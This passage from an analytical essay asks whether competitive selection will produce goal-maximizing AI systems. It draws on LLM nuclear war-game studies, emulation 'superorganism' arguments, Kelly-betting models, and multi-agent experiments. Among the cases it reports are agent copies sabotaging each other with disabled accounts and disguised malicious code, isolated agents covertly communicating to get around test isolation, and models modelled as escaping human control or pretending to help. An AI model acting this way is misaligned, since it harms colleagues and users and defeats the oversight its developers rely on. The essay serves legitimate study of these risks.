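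This is a strong reply to the prediction that war will produce AI systems that relentlessly pursue their own goals, but it is much less reassuring about what states will do with obedient systems. An agent that stops when told may have no other side constraints, and the demand for obedience that rules out goals of its own also rules out scruples, such as a refusal to fire on a crowd. A government could then use such agents to pursue its own goals relentlessly. Also, commanders can select only for the obedience they see in tests and exercises, which may not resemble a crisis.

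### Language models in war games

Recent war games give some idea of how large that difference could be. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their choices didn't have to match their announcements. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

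| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against rivals | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games with all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the games, though using the weapons was less common. GPT-5.2 entered all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

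Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it a safe choice. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games and lost every one it played against a rival. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of the time. This suggests that its values change with the context, though an agent with a single goal could behave similarly, because a player about to lose for good has little reason to hold back. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which could explain part of the change.

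The results only partly support the idea that unscrupulous systems win. Claude did best overall by being honest at low stakes, then doing more than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It was also the only one of the three models that never reached all-out nuclear war. Twelve games are too few to rank the models with confidence, since a player with an even chance of winning each game would win at least eight of them about 19 per cent of the time.

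Jensen and colleagues tested more models, but on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied which country the model advised and how they framed the crisis. Eight models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

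A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43 per cent of the time, though the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, which may have caused some of the inconsistency. A commander who wants predictable advice would have good reason to reject such a system or demand that its developer make it more consistent. Either response would select for systems that follow the commander's priorities coherently.

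Each model's forcefulness also varied between escalation, arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them, and the most forceful model in one area was often not the most forceful in another. A defense ministry that picked the most aggressive adviser for a border crisis might therefore end up with a fairly accommodating one for arms-control talks.

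## Selection among copies of the same model

A company that likes an AI agent's work can copy the agent in full, including its weights, prompt and memory. No animal, firm or state can reproduce like this. The copies may then behave more like the cells of one body than like rival animals, and compete as a unit. A group of copies that work towards the same end could do much better than a group whose members have to guard against each other. So this version of the selection argument implies that copies will share goals, but not that they will have only one.

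### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, developed the argument for the case of emulations, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's job. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

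Most of the advantage comes from being able to delete copies freely. Suppose an emulated accountant works best in the first hour after a rest. Its owner could save it while it is rested, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, so its owner would have to pay for guards.

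Deletion also makes it easier to experiment. An owner could teach thousands of copies in different ways, use the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Deletion keeps values stable too, because copies of one saved state start with the same loyalties and are deleted before they develop new ones.

Shulman pointed out that it doesn't matter why emulations are willing to be deleted. Some might believe that they survive as long as a near-identical copy does, and others might resemble soldiers who would die for their country. Copies with many different values could therefore form a superorganism, as long as they agreed about when to accept deletion. The argument doesn't require them to be relentless or to have a simple goal.

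The argument also has less force for today's AI agents than for emulations. Firms routinely end an agent's run when its job is done, and they rarely need to guard against its objections. Since nearly every developer can already do this, it can't help one lineage spread at the expense of another. If some lineages began to resist being shut down, ease of shutdown would matter again, but the resistant lineages would be at a disadvantage.

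### Hanson's market and his objections

The economist Robin Hanson had already described how owners of emulations would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its hardware cost to rent, until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Shulman argued that in such a market, a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that couldn't pay would stop running. Superorganisms would therefore dominate unless governments stopped them, but a country that banned them might soon fall behind one that didn't. A superorganism might also be readier to start a war, because it could replace its members with new copies even if retaliation destroyed 90 per cent of them.

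In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that shared values help with coordination but doubts that maintaining them on a large scale is worthwhile. The parts of one brain share values closely, the members of a team somewhat less closely, and the citizens of a nation much less. Hanson suspects that a large mind can't keep its values in a small file that every part uses. As the parts adapt to local conditions, their values change, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of resources.

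Resetting every copy to a saved state would prevent this, but it would also erase what the copies had learned. If one copy becomes a good tax lawyer and another a good surgeon, there may be no way to merge them. Suppose two companies run 1,000 copies each. The first lets its copies specialize and needs 100 of them to check the others, which leaves 900 for productive work. The second resets its copies every day and needs only 20 checkers, which leaves 980. If the daily reset makes each copy 10 per cent worse at its job, those 980 copies do only as much work as 882 specialists, and the second company loses to the first.

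This objection is weaker for language models than for emulated brains. An agent can write down what it has learned, and a freshly reset copy can read the notes, so a company can recover some of the benefit of specialization. But the notes can also pass on changes in values, so the company has to check the notes too.

Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts would achieve most of the gains Shulman attributes to shared values. Before its owner creates it, a copy could agree to start with certain resources and to stop running when it can no longer pay for hardware. A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to protect it from other lineages, and could apply the same rules among its own members with little extra effort. Hanson does expect companies to train one emulation intensively for a range of tasks and then copy it, and he expects those copies to coordinate a bit better as a result.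 This suggests groups of copies the size of a large team or firm, but gives no reason to expect a group that takes over the world.

Shulman thought superorganisms might eventually stop competing with each other. Two countries that distrusted each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies from each side, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they couldn't use any secrets they learned. If this worked, selection might stop before it favored any particular goal for long.

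### Economies of scale

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in 2019 that AI would make much larger organizations profitable. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales, but they have to pay for managers, audits and internal disputes, partly because their employees want different things. These costs limit companies' size. AI copies with the same goals would avoid many of them. Copies that all obeyed the same person would have the same advantage without maximizing anything.

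In Dai's view, agents with different goals could get this benefit by merging. They would jointly build a successor to pursue a weighted compromise between their goals, and hand over their resources to it. The successor could well be a coherent maximizer of that compromise, like the pizza committee after its deal. Each agent would have to be sure that the others had really handed over their resources.

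Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some evidence about whether groups of copies avoid the usual problems of large groups. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents, all running the same model, to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code. The drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely working on each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents really shared files and still merged a high proportion of their changes.

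These agents had the same assignment, so their problem was mainly coordination, not distrust. Another of Anthropic's tests isolated this problem by giving each of four agents different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, so that the group could find the best option only by combining them. Groups running most models chose correctly 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Shared goals alone therefore don't produce Dai's economies of scale, but better models may make them possible.

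### Copies with opposing tasks

Copies of the same model can easily have different goals, because their goals depend on their instructions as well as their shared weights. If a shop and its supplier both use Claude to negotiate, the shop's copy will try to lower the price and the supplier's copy will try to raise it.

Anthropic tested a more extreme case after seeing similar behavior in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In runs of up to four hours, the copies assumed that someone was deliberately interfering with their work and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

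Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their assignments. The copy assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust.

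So identical weights do not guarantee shared goals. The truces suggest that the copies shared some values, such as an unwillingness to harm colleagues, but these values had little effect until the copies understood why they were in conflict. We would expect this if the agents' values depend on context. A lineage of such agents could work well together in one situation and fight in another. To prevent the fights, a company would have to coordinate its instructions or train the agents to look for a truce.

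### Agents that gave up their own chances

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 looks at first like much better evidence for superorganisms. During cybersecurity tests, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and began to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

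Many of these agents believed they had little to lose, because they expected to fail anyway. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that giving up this chance would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. It would expect to lose 0.01 successes, and the others would expect to gain one in total. It would therefore make the sacrifice if it valued another agent's success more than 1 per cent as much as its own.

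Other agents often had to recruit and pressure the volunteers, which would hardly have been necessary if they all had the same goal. One agent proposed a type of risky experiment but dropped its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too great. The agents also ran on more than one model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and this shared problem, rather than shared weights, probably united them.

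OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers a partial explanation. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from training in which they had worked in teams. It also found that agents adopted goals from each other and sometimes got in the way of each other's work. It concluded that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

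i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train models to be agreeable, they may have learned about solidarity from human writing, or training may have rewarded them for the success of a team. If team training is the cause, we should expect more behavior of this kind. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on prompts alone to make agents cooperate. Developers may then create loyal groups of copies before competition between groups has had much effect.

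The incident is also an example of selection by people. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible and delayed other training runs. Even if the agents' cooperation helped the group, it probably made their lineage less likely to spread.

### Teams with different priorities from their members

Even when copies share weights and goals, a team of them can have different priorities from a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

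The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so each agent's program showed how much the agent was willing to spend to save lives.

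With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. However, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on the task of recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. More capable models therefore don't reliably make better or worse team members.

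Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave problems to others. Agents in teams concentrated on their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or to fix any harm they discovered. In the statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

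Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Statistical analysis alone can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, but the success of this remedy makes that explanation more plausible.

These results suggest that competition could weaken side constraints without selecting for maximizers. Because the two goals conflicted, programs that missed more sepsis cases generally cost less. A hospital that looked only at costs would prefer the team's program, even though each member of the team might have been careful working alone. If other hospitals copied this division of labor, the indifference to patients would spread without any change to the models' weights.

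### How a group becomes a unit of selection

Selection can act on a team as a whole only if teams produce new teams that resemble them. Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a new evolutionary individual appears when reproduction and heredity start to operate at the level of the group, as happened when single cells formed multicellular organisms. Biologists call such a change "fraternal" if the members are related, as cells in a body are, and "egalitarian" if they are not, as when two different microbes merged to form the ancestor of all complex cells. A team of copies resembles a fraternal group, while a team that combines models from several developers resembles an egalitarian one and has to do more to align its members' interests.

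Rainey thinks today's language models don't qualify as such individuals because they persist and change through retraining without reproducing independently. But he thinks AI could make businesses qualify. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If a hotel chain put its routines, records and decision-making into a system of AI agents, it could copy the whole system into each new hotel and hire new people to work with it. This would remove much of the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in corporate evolution.

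The essay *Fruit of Preterition*, which calls its theory "coalitional Darwinism", explains how the members of a group can come to share one fate. The group has to keep out exploitative outsiders, police its own members, and suppress competition between them. The hotel chain could have its agents ignore messages from outside the system and appoint one of them to audit the rest. It would also have to copy whole teams. If it instead copied whichever booking agent reported the most sales, an agent that took credit for its colleagues' sales would spread through the team, even if the hotel lost money.

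According to the essay, related members of a group need less policing, and identical ones could cooperate crudely because each could expect the others to act as it does. Anthropic's experiments show that such agents don't automatically cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then all cheated at once. In one run, another group sharing a system with limited capacity made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

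Bodies have a similar problem even though their cells are nearly identical. Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have become independent lineages. Similarly, if one agent in a team wrote a note with an instruction for every reader to pass it on, the note could spread from one agent's memory to another's whether or not it helped the team.

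### Does selection preserve internal conflict?

*Fruit of Preterition* also argues that selection leaves some conflict inside successful groups. Suppose a habit gives a member an advantage s and costs its group r times as much. Because luck hides small advantages in small populations, the habit can spread and persist if:

1/(number of members) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × number of groups)

For example, suppose 20 hotel chains compete, and 10,000 prompts compete for use within them. A habit makes a prompt spread 1 per cent faster but makes its chain grow 1 per cent more slowly. Selection among prompts can favour the habit, because 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100, far above 1, but selection among chains is too weak to remove it, because 1 per cent of 20 is only 0.2. If the habit slowed the chain's growth by 10 per cent, the figure for chains would be 2, and selection among them could start to remove the habit.

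The essay also suggests that this conflict is useful, because selection needs variety to act on. Its example is introns, parasitic DNA that evolved mechanisms for cutting and joining genetic material, which their hosts later used. On this view, a lineage that explores new possibilities will also be somewhat incoherent, so stronger selection doesn't always produce a more coherent agent. That would undermine a central prediction of the selection argument. However, the essay claims only that such effects are possible in principle, and its inequality is a rough approximation.

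The inequality also shows only that harmful habits can last, not that they are useful. A habit that does too little harm for selection to act on would persist even if it never led to a useful discovery.

The claim that groups of copies need variety has better support. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents gave a piece of work the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. But variety can also arise without conflict. Agents that searched for security flaws together learned, without fighting, to specialize in different kinds of flaw. A developer can also try new prompts on spare copies, much as Shulman proposed for emulations, without disturbing the working team.

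Repeated testing can also reveal harms that natural selection would fail to remove because of luck. Harmful habits are therefore most likely to survive where nobody measures the whole team's performance, and a developer who does measure it can remove them without giving up variety. The most useful conflict in Anthropic's experiments was probably the contest between programming languages, which showed the copies which version ran best. They held it only after agreeing to stop sabotaging each other.

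## Selection when all copies face the same risk

Running many copies of an agent protects its owner against some kinds of bad luck but not others. If each of a thousand copies has a 1 per cent chance of annoying its customer, customers will drop about ten and keep the rest. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a new law bans what the agent does, either all thousand stay in use or none do. The ban is a shared risk, meaning one that affects all members of a lineage at once, so their losses don't average out.

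When all copies face the same risk, a lineage can have the highest average gain in resources and still be almost certain to die out. This is a problem for the selection argument, which assumes that the agents that gain the most resources end up with the most copies.

### The Kelly bet

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a gambler can bet any amount on heads at even odds. Each dollar bet earns 20 cents on average, so staking everything on every flip maximizes expected wealth. After ten flips, gamblers who do this have on average about 6.2 times their starting money. But 99.4 per cent of them have nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent who win all ten flips and have 1,024 times what they started with.

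Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what a gambler should do instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction b of the remaining money each time, a win multiplies the money by 1 + b and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b. Because these results multiply, the average of their logarithms determines how fast the money grows in the long run:

growth rate = 0.6 ln(1 + b) + 0.4 ln(1 − b)

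The growth rate is highest, at about 2 per cent a flip, when b is 20 per cent. Staking 40 per cent would double the average gain on each flip, but the growth rate would be slightly below zero, so the gambler would slowly go broke. Kelly showed that if the game never ends, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing fraction will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

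Even people who know some finance often don't use this strategy. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on such a coin for half an hour, with winnings capped at $250. Simulations suggested that 95 per cent would reach the cap if they bet a constant 10 to 20 per cent of their balance on each flip, but only 21 per cent did, and 28 per cent went bust. Eighteen players bet their whole balance on a single flip.

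Kelly emphasized that the logarithm comes in only because winnings compound, not because of how the gambler values money. In Kelly's counterexample, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should maximize his expected gain on each bet. Similarly, if a firm uses an AI agent's earnings to make more copies of the agent, growth compounds and caution is an advantage. If the firm runs a fixed number of copies and gives the earnings to shareholders, the agent with the highest average earnings is the best choice.

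### A lineage that divides its copies

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this mathematics to agents that have to choose between finishing a task and following a rule. In one example, someone asks an assistant to share a document. The task action is to send it, and the conduct action is to withhold it. In each generation, all copies of the assistant face the same situation, and the environment then rewards the same action for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

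Suppose the environment rewards sending in 80 per cent of generations and withholding in 20 per cent. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always sends. But if every copy always sends, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards withholding, which on average happens in the fifth generation. When a share f of the copies sends, and p is the probability that the environment rewards sending, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

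growth rate = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. The fastest-growing lineage therefore has 80 per cent of its copies send the document and 20 per cent withhold it, even though each copy succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If m is 2, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent a generation in the long run. Biologists call this kind of protection bet-hedging, and choosing each option as often as it succeeds is called probability matching.

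Any other division of the copies costs the lineage some growth. The loss is equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

A lineage that sends 90 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. The lineage falls behind the 80/20 lineage by about 4.3 per cent a generation, so after 52 generations it is a tenth as large. The loss is infinite for a lineage that always sends.

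The hedge works even if no copy has mixed values. A lineage could consist of single-minded senders and single-minded withholders, as long as each new generation again contained 80 per cent senders. But if senders produced only senders, only withholders would survive the first generation that rewarded withholding. So the lineage has to pass on the mixture. Language models can do this quite easily, because they generate words partly at random and identical copies often act differently.

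### Task-only, fixed-weight and learned policies

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent might settle conflicts between the task and the rule.

A task-only policy always takes the task action. It is the best possible policy in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. In OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity tests, for example, agents succeeded only by capturing a hidden flag. Such a test favors agents that get the flag by any route, although Brennan and colleagues say the incident doesn't establish how those agents acquired their behavior. Outside the sandbox, a task-only lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

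Giving the agent a second goal doesn't solve this problem if the agent still always picks the option with the higher total score. It then takes the same action whenever a given situation comes up, and its lineage disappears as soon as the environment rewards the other action. This counts against the prediction that coherent maximizers will win, since we would normally expect them to always pick the highest-scoring option.

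A fixed-weight policy adds up the two goals with fixed weights and chooses partly at random, taking the higher-scoring option more often. It never dies out, but a valuable enough task can always make it break a rule. Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations in which task urgency and the seriousness of breaking the rule each ranged from 0.25 to 3. People never rewarded the task action when seriousness was 2 or more. At a seriousness of 2.5, an agent with the best-fitting weights would break the rule about 0.5 per cent of the time when urgency was 1 and 29 per cent of the time when it was 3. If urgency rose to 6, it would do so over 99 per cent of the time. The policy loses about 0.074 in growth per generation.

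A learned policy counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation, and acts in roughly those proportions. After 139 encounters with a situation in which people never reward the task action, it takes that action about 0.7 per cent of the time, however urgent the task. The policy took about 1,260 generations to overtake the best fixed weights, and after 20,000 generations its loss had fallen to 0.005. Selection can change a population's average behavior in exactly the same way without any agent learning, if many lineages with different fixed mixtures of actions compete and the mixtures start out evenly spread.

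The learned policy does well because it can adjust to each situation separately. It resembles an agent with contextual values, since the strength of the rule depends on the situation, but Brennan and colleagues point out that an agent could make the same choices by calculating a single score for each action. Keeping the two goals apart makes no difference to how well the policy does, so the comparison favors flexible agents over rigid ones, but not pluralistic agents over unified ones.

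Further training can reverse the learned policy's behavior. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded only conduct, the policy takes 100 sandbox encounters before it breaks the rule at least half the time. An evaluator who checks one copy per encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience can switch much sooner. In one example, it switches within seven sandbox encounters, no matter how much experience with people came first.

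Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same simulated environment. Networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on their whole history, came close to the growth-maximizing mixture. Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. That strategy is best for a single copy, but it is fatal for the lineage because all copies face the same risk. AI developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, so ordinary training may push agents away from the mixture that selection favors under shared risk. These networks are far too small to settle the question, though.

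### Hard prohibitions

A hard prohibition removes an action from the agent's options in certain situations, whatever it experiences. Brennan and colleagues calculated how likely 100 copies are to survive 139 encounters with one such situation under different policies:

| Policy | People never reward the action, and one violation ends the deployment | People reward the action 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
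| Learner with no initial leaning | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Learner with a strong leaning against the action | 25% | 0.1% |
| Learner that starts 99.9% sure people never reward it | 91% | 0.5% |
| Hard prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the deployment ends if people reward the action while none of the 100 copies is taking it. Violations don't end the deployment.

According to the selection argument, competition will remove side constraints, but the first column suggests that it would preserve some of them. If a regulator would withdraw a banking agent everywhere after a single theft, only agents that never steal will survive. But a mistaken prohibition can eliminate an agent just as effectively. A medical agent that never shared a patient's records would fail in a hospital that occasionally needed them in an emergency. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions only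 for specific situations in which the designer is sure of the rule.

### Helping people as insurance

In *Alignment by Socialization*, the environment rewards the task or the rule. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by two of the same economists, asks whether selection could favor helping people even when nobody pays for the help. A helpful copy spends part of what it earns on serving people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally, a failure in their shared weights or computers affects the whole lineage. The copies then recover only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

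If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. The lineage pays a premium in normal generations and benefits after a failure. Suppose a failure happens with probability p in each generation and helping costs a share c of a copy's earnings. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own capacity to restore copies is a, and people's capacity is h. The share of helpful behavior that makes the lineage grow fastest is then:

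helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the best share is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get when people restore them by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage can provide for itself.

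Suppose failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of earnings. If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself, the best share of helpful behavior is 20 per cent. That share falls to about 15 per cent if s is 95 per cent, and to zero if s is below about 85.5 per cent. Once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20 per cent of people's capacity, selection favors no help, however accurately people choose which copies to restore.

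People can do much better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times. If the reward covers the cost of helping, the fastest-growing lineage helps all the time, even without the threat of a disaster. If s is 90 per cent and helping costs 10 per cent of earnings, the reward has to be at least 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal earnings. These rewards probably matter more in practice than the insurance, because firms already pay for software that is useful to them.

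Lo and Zhao also ask whether selection would favor enough help for people to survive, assuming that self-directed AI harms them. They drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for the model's parameters. With insurance alone, and lineages that could not restore themselves, selection favored enough help in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. When people also paid a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal earnings, this rose to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao stress that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters.

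### How the insurance erodes

Even when selection favors helping people, it can later undermine the conditions for helping, because a lineage may invest in its own backup systems instead. In the model, the best share of helpful behavior drops abruptly to zero as soon as a dollar spent on backups buys more protection than a dollar spent on helping.

Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each doubling of the population halves the help available per copy. In the example with perfect targeting, a lineage whose own capacity starts at 5 per cent of people's would pass the 20 per cent limit after slightly more than two doublings.

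People may also stop targeting, because checking which systems have been helpful takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the result, people who skip the checking do better, and in the model, selection among people eliminates it. Checking can survive if the people who do it get enough extra benefit, but only once enough others are checking too.

Another option is to penalize self-directed copies by limiting how many offspring they leave. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces a copy's offspring by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. Copies that genuinely help win only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed copies win. If it is stronger, pretenders win, because evaluators sometimes punish honest copies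 by mistake but never catch pretenders.

These penalties also have to last. Suppose they end, and people then restore helpful and self-directed copies equally often. If helping costs 5 per cent of earnings and failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed copies would fall by about 92 per cent within 50 AI generations.

The insurance also depends on copies acting differently from each other. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose copies all act the same way in any one generation. In the example where s is 95 per cent, this uniform lineage does best by never helping, while independent copies would help about 15 per cent of the time. Even with perfect targeting, the uniform lineage stops helping once its own capacity to restore copies reaches about 0.6 per cent of people's, whereas independent copies stop at 20 per cent. A lineage would lose the insurance if its copies shared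 one judgment about what to do, but working together would not by itself remove it. Shulman's superorganisms, for example, could keep the insurance by deliberately assigning some copies to help.

### How much of the risk is shared

The advantage of an 80/20 mixture depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all copies face the same outcome. Brennan and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the environment rewards the same action for every copy in only some generations. In the others, the rewarded action is determined separately for each copy. The best share of task actions rises from 80 to about 88 per cent if copies share an outcome in half of the generations, and to about 97 per cent if they share one in a tenth. If they never share one, the lineage should always choose the task.

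Today's agents mostly work for separate customers who judge them separately, so much of their risk is probably independent. Platform rules, new laws and flaws in shared weights are exceptions because they can affect many copies at once. The federal ban on Anthropic's products also did this, although copies of Claude that worked for other customers could keep working.

The second assumption is that a copy that takes the wrong action leaves no successors. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. In the 80/20 example, suppose that copies that fail to complete a rewarded task still leave no successors, but copies that break a rule leave at least a fifth of their usual number. The fastest-growing lineage then always chooses the task. It also does so if either kind of mistake halves a copy's successors. Most mistakes lose an AI product only some of its business, so selection favors relentlessness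 in this version of the model.

Milder consequences can also favor restraint. Suppose a copy still loses all its successors when it is punished for breaking a rule, but loses only half of them when it refuses a rewarded task. The best policy is then never to break the rule, as long as the environment rewards breaking it no more than half the time. An agent following this policy could still learn, by always keeping the rule while the evidence supported it and dropping it if the evidence changed enough.

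Software lineages also have a protection that animals lack, because a developer can save the weights and restart the lineage after every running copy has failed. Viswanathan (2016) showed in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* that it can be rational for a gambler to stake all of the money in the game if the gambler has more money outside it. For example, a gambler with $25 in the game and $100 in the bank might sensibly stake the whole $25 on a single flip, since it is only 20 per cent of the total. Similarly, it can be rational for a developer with other products and a saved copy of the weights to run a lineage that takes extreme risks. This protection would fail if a ban or a loss of trust prevented the restart.

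Cautious lineages also have to last until the disaster comes. *Fruit of Preterition* describes a tribe that can live in a garden, where each generation it grows tenfold but has a 1 per cent chance of dying out, or on a heath, where it safely grows by 10 per cent. In the long run, only tribes that stay on the heath survive. But if two equally large tribes make different choices, there is a 90 per cent chance that after ten generations the garden tribe will still be alive and will outnumber the heath tribe by almost four billion to one. If the two tribes compete for the same land, there will be nobody left on the heath to benefit when disaster strikes the garden. AI lineages face this problem when they compete for the same chips and customers, unlike Kelly's gamblers, whose winnings don't reduce one another's.

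Selection for the right mixture can be slow even when it works. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, after human control ended, a population typically needed 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to the growth-maximizing share of helpful behavior. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* finds that lineages adapt faster if they pass on what they learn, and fastest if agents also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. These methods would help most when the relevant evidence arrives often, because a lineage can't learn much by trial and error about a disaster that happens once in a hundred generations.

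The evidence from living things is mixed. People who repeatedly guess which of two options will pay off tend to choose each option about as often as it pays off, which is called probability matching, instead of always picking the better one. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) offers an evolutionary explanation for such seemingly irrational decisions. As *To maximize or randomize?* explains, matching can be best for a population if its members all face the same risk. But many other species stick with the better option. *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) seeks an explanation in cognitive limits instead, by simulating the evolution of artificial animals that had to predict a repeating sequence. If that approach is right, human probability matching may tell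 us little about shared risk.

### Log growth as a single goal

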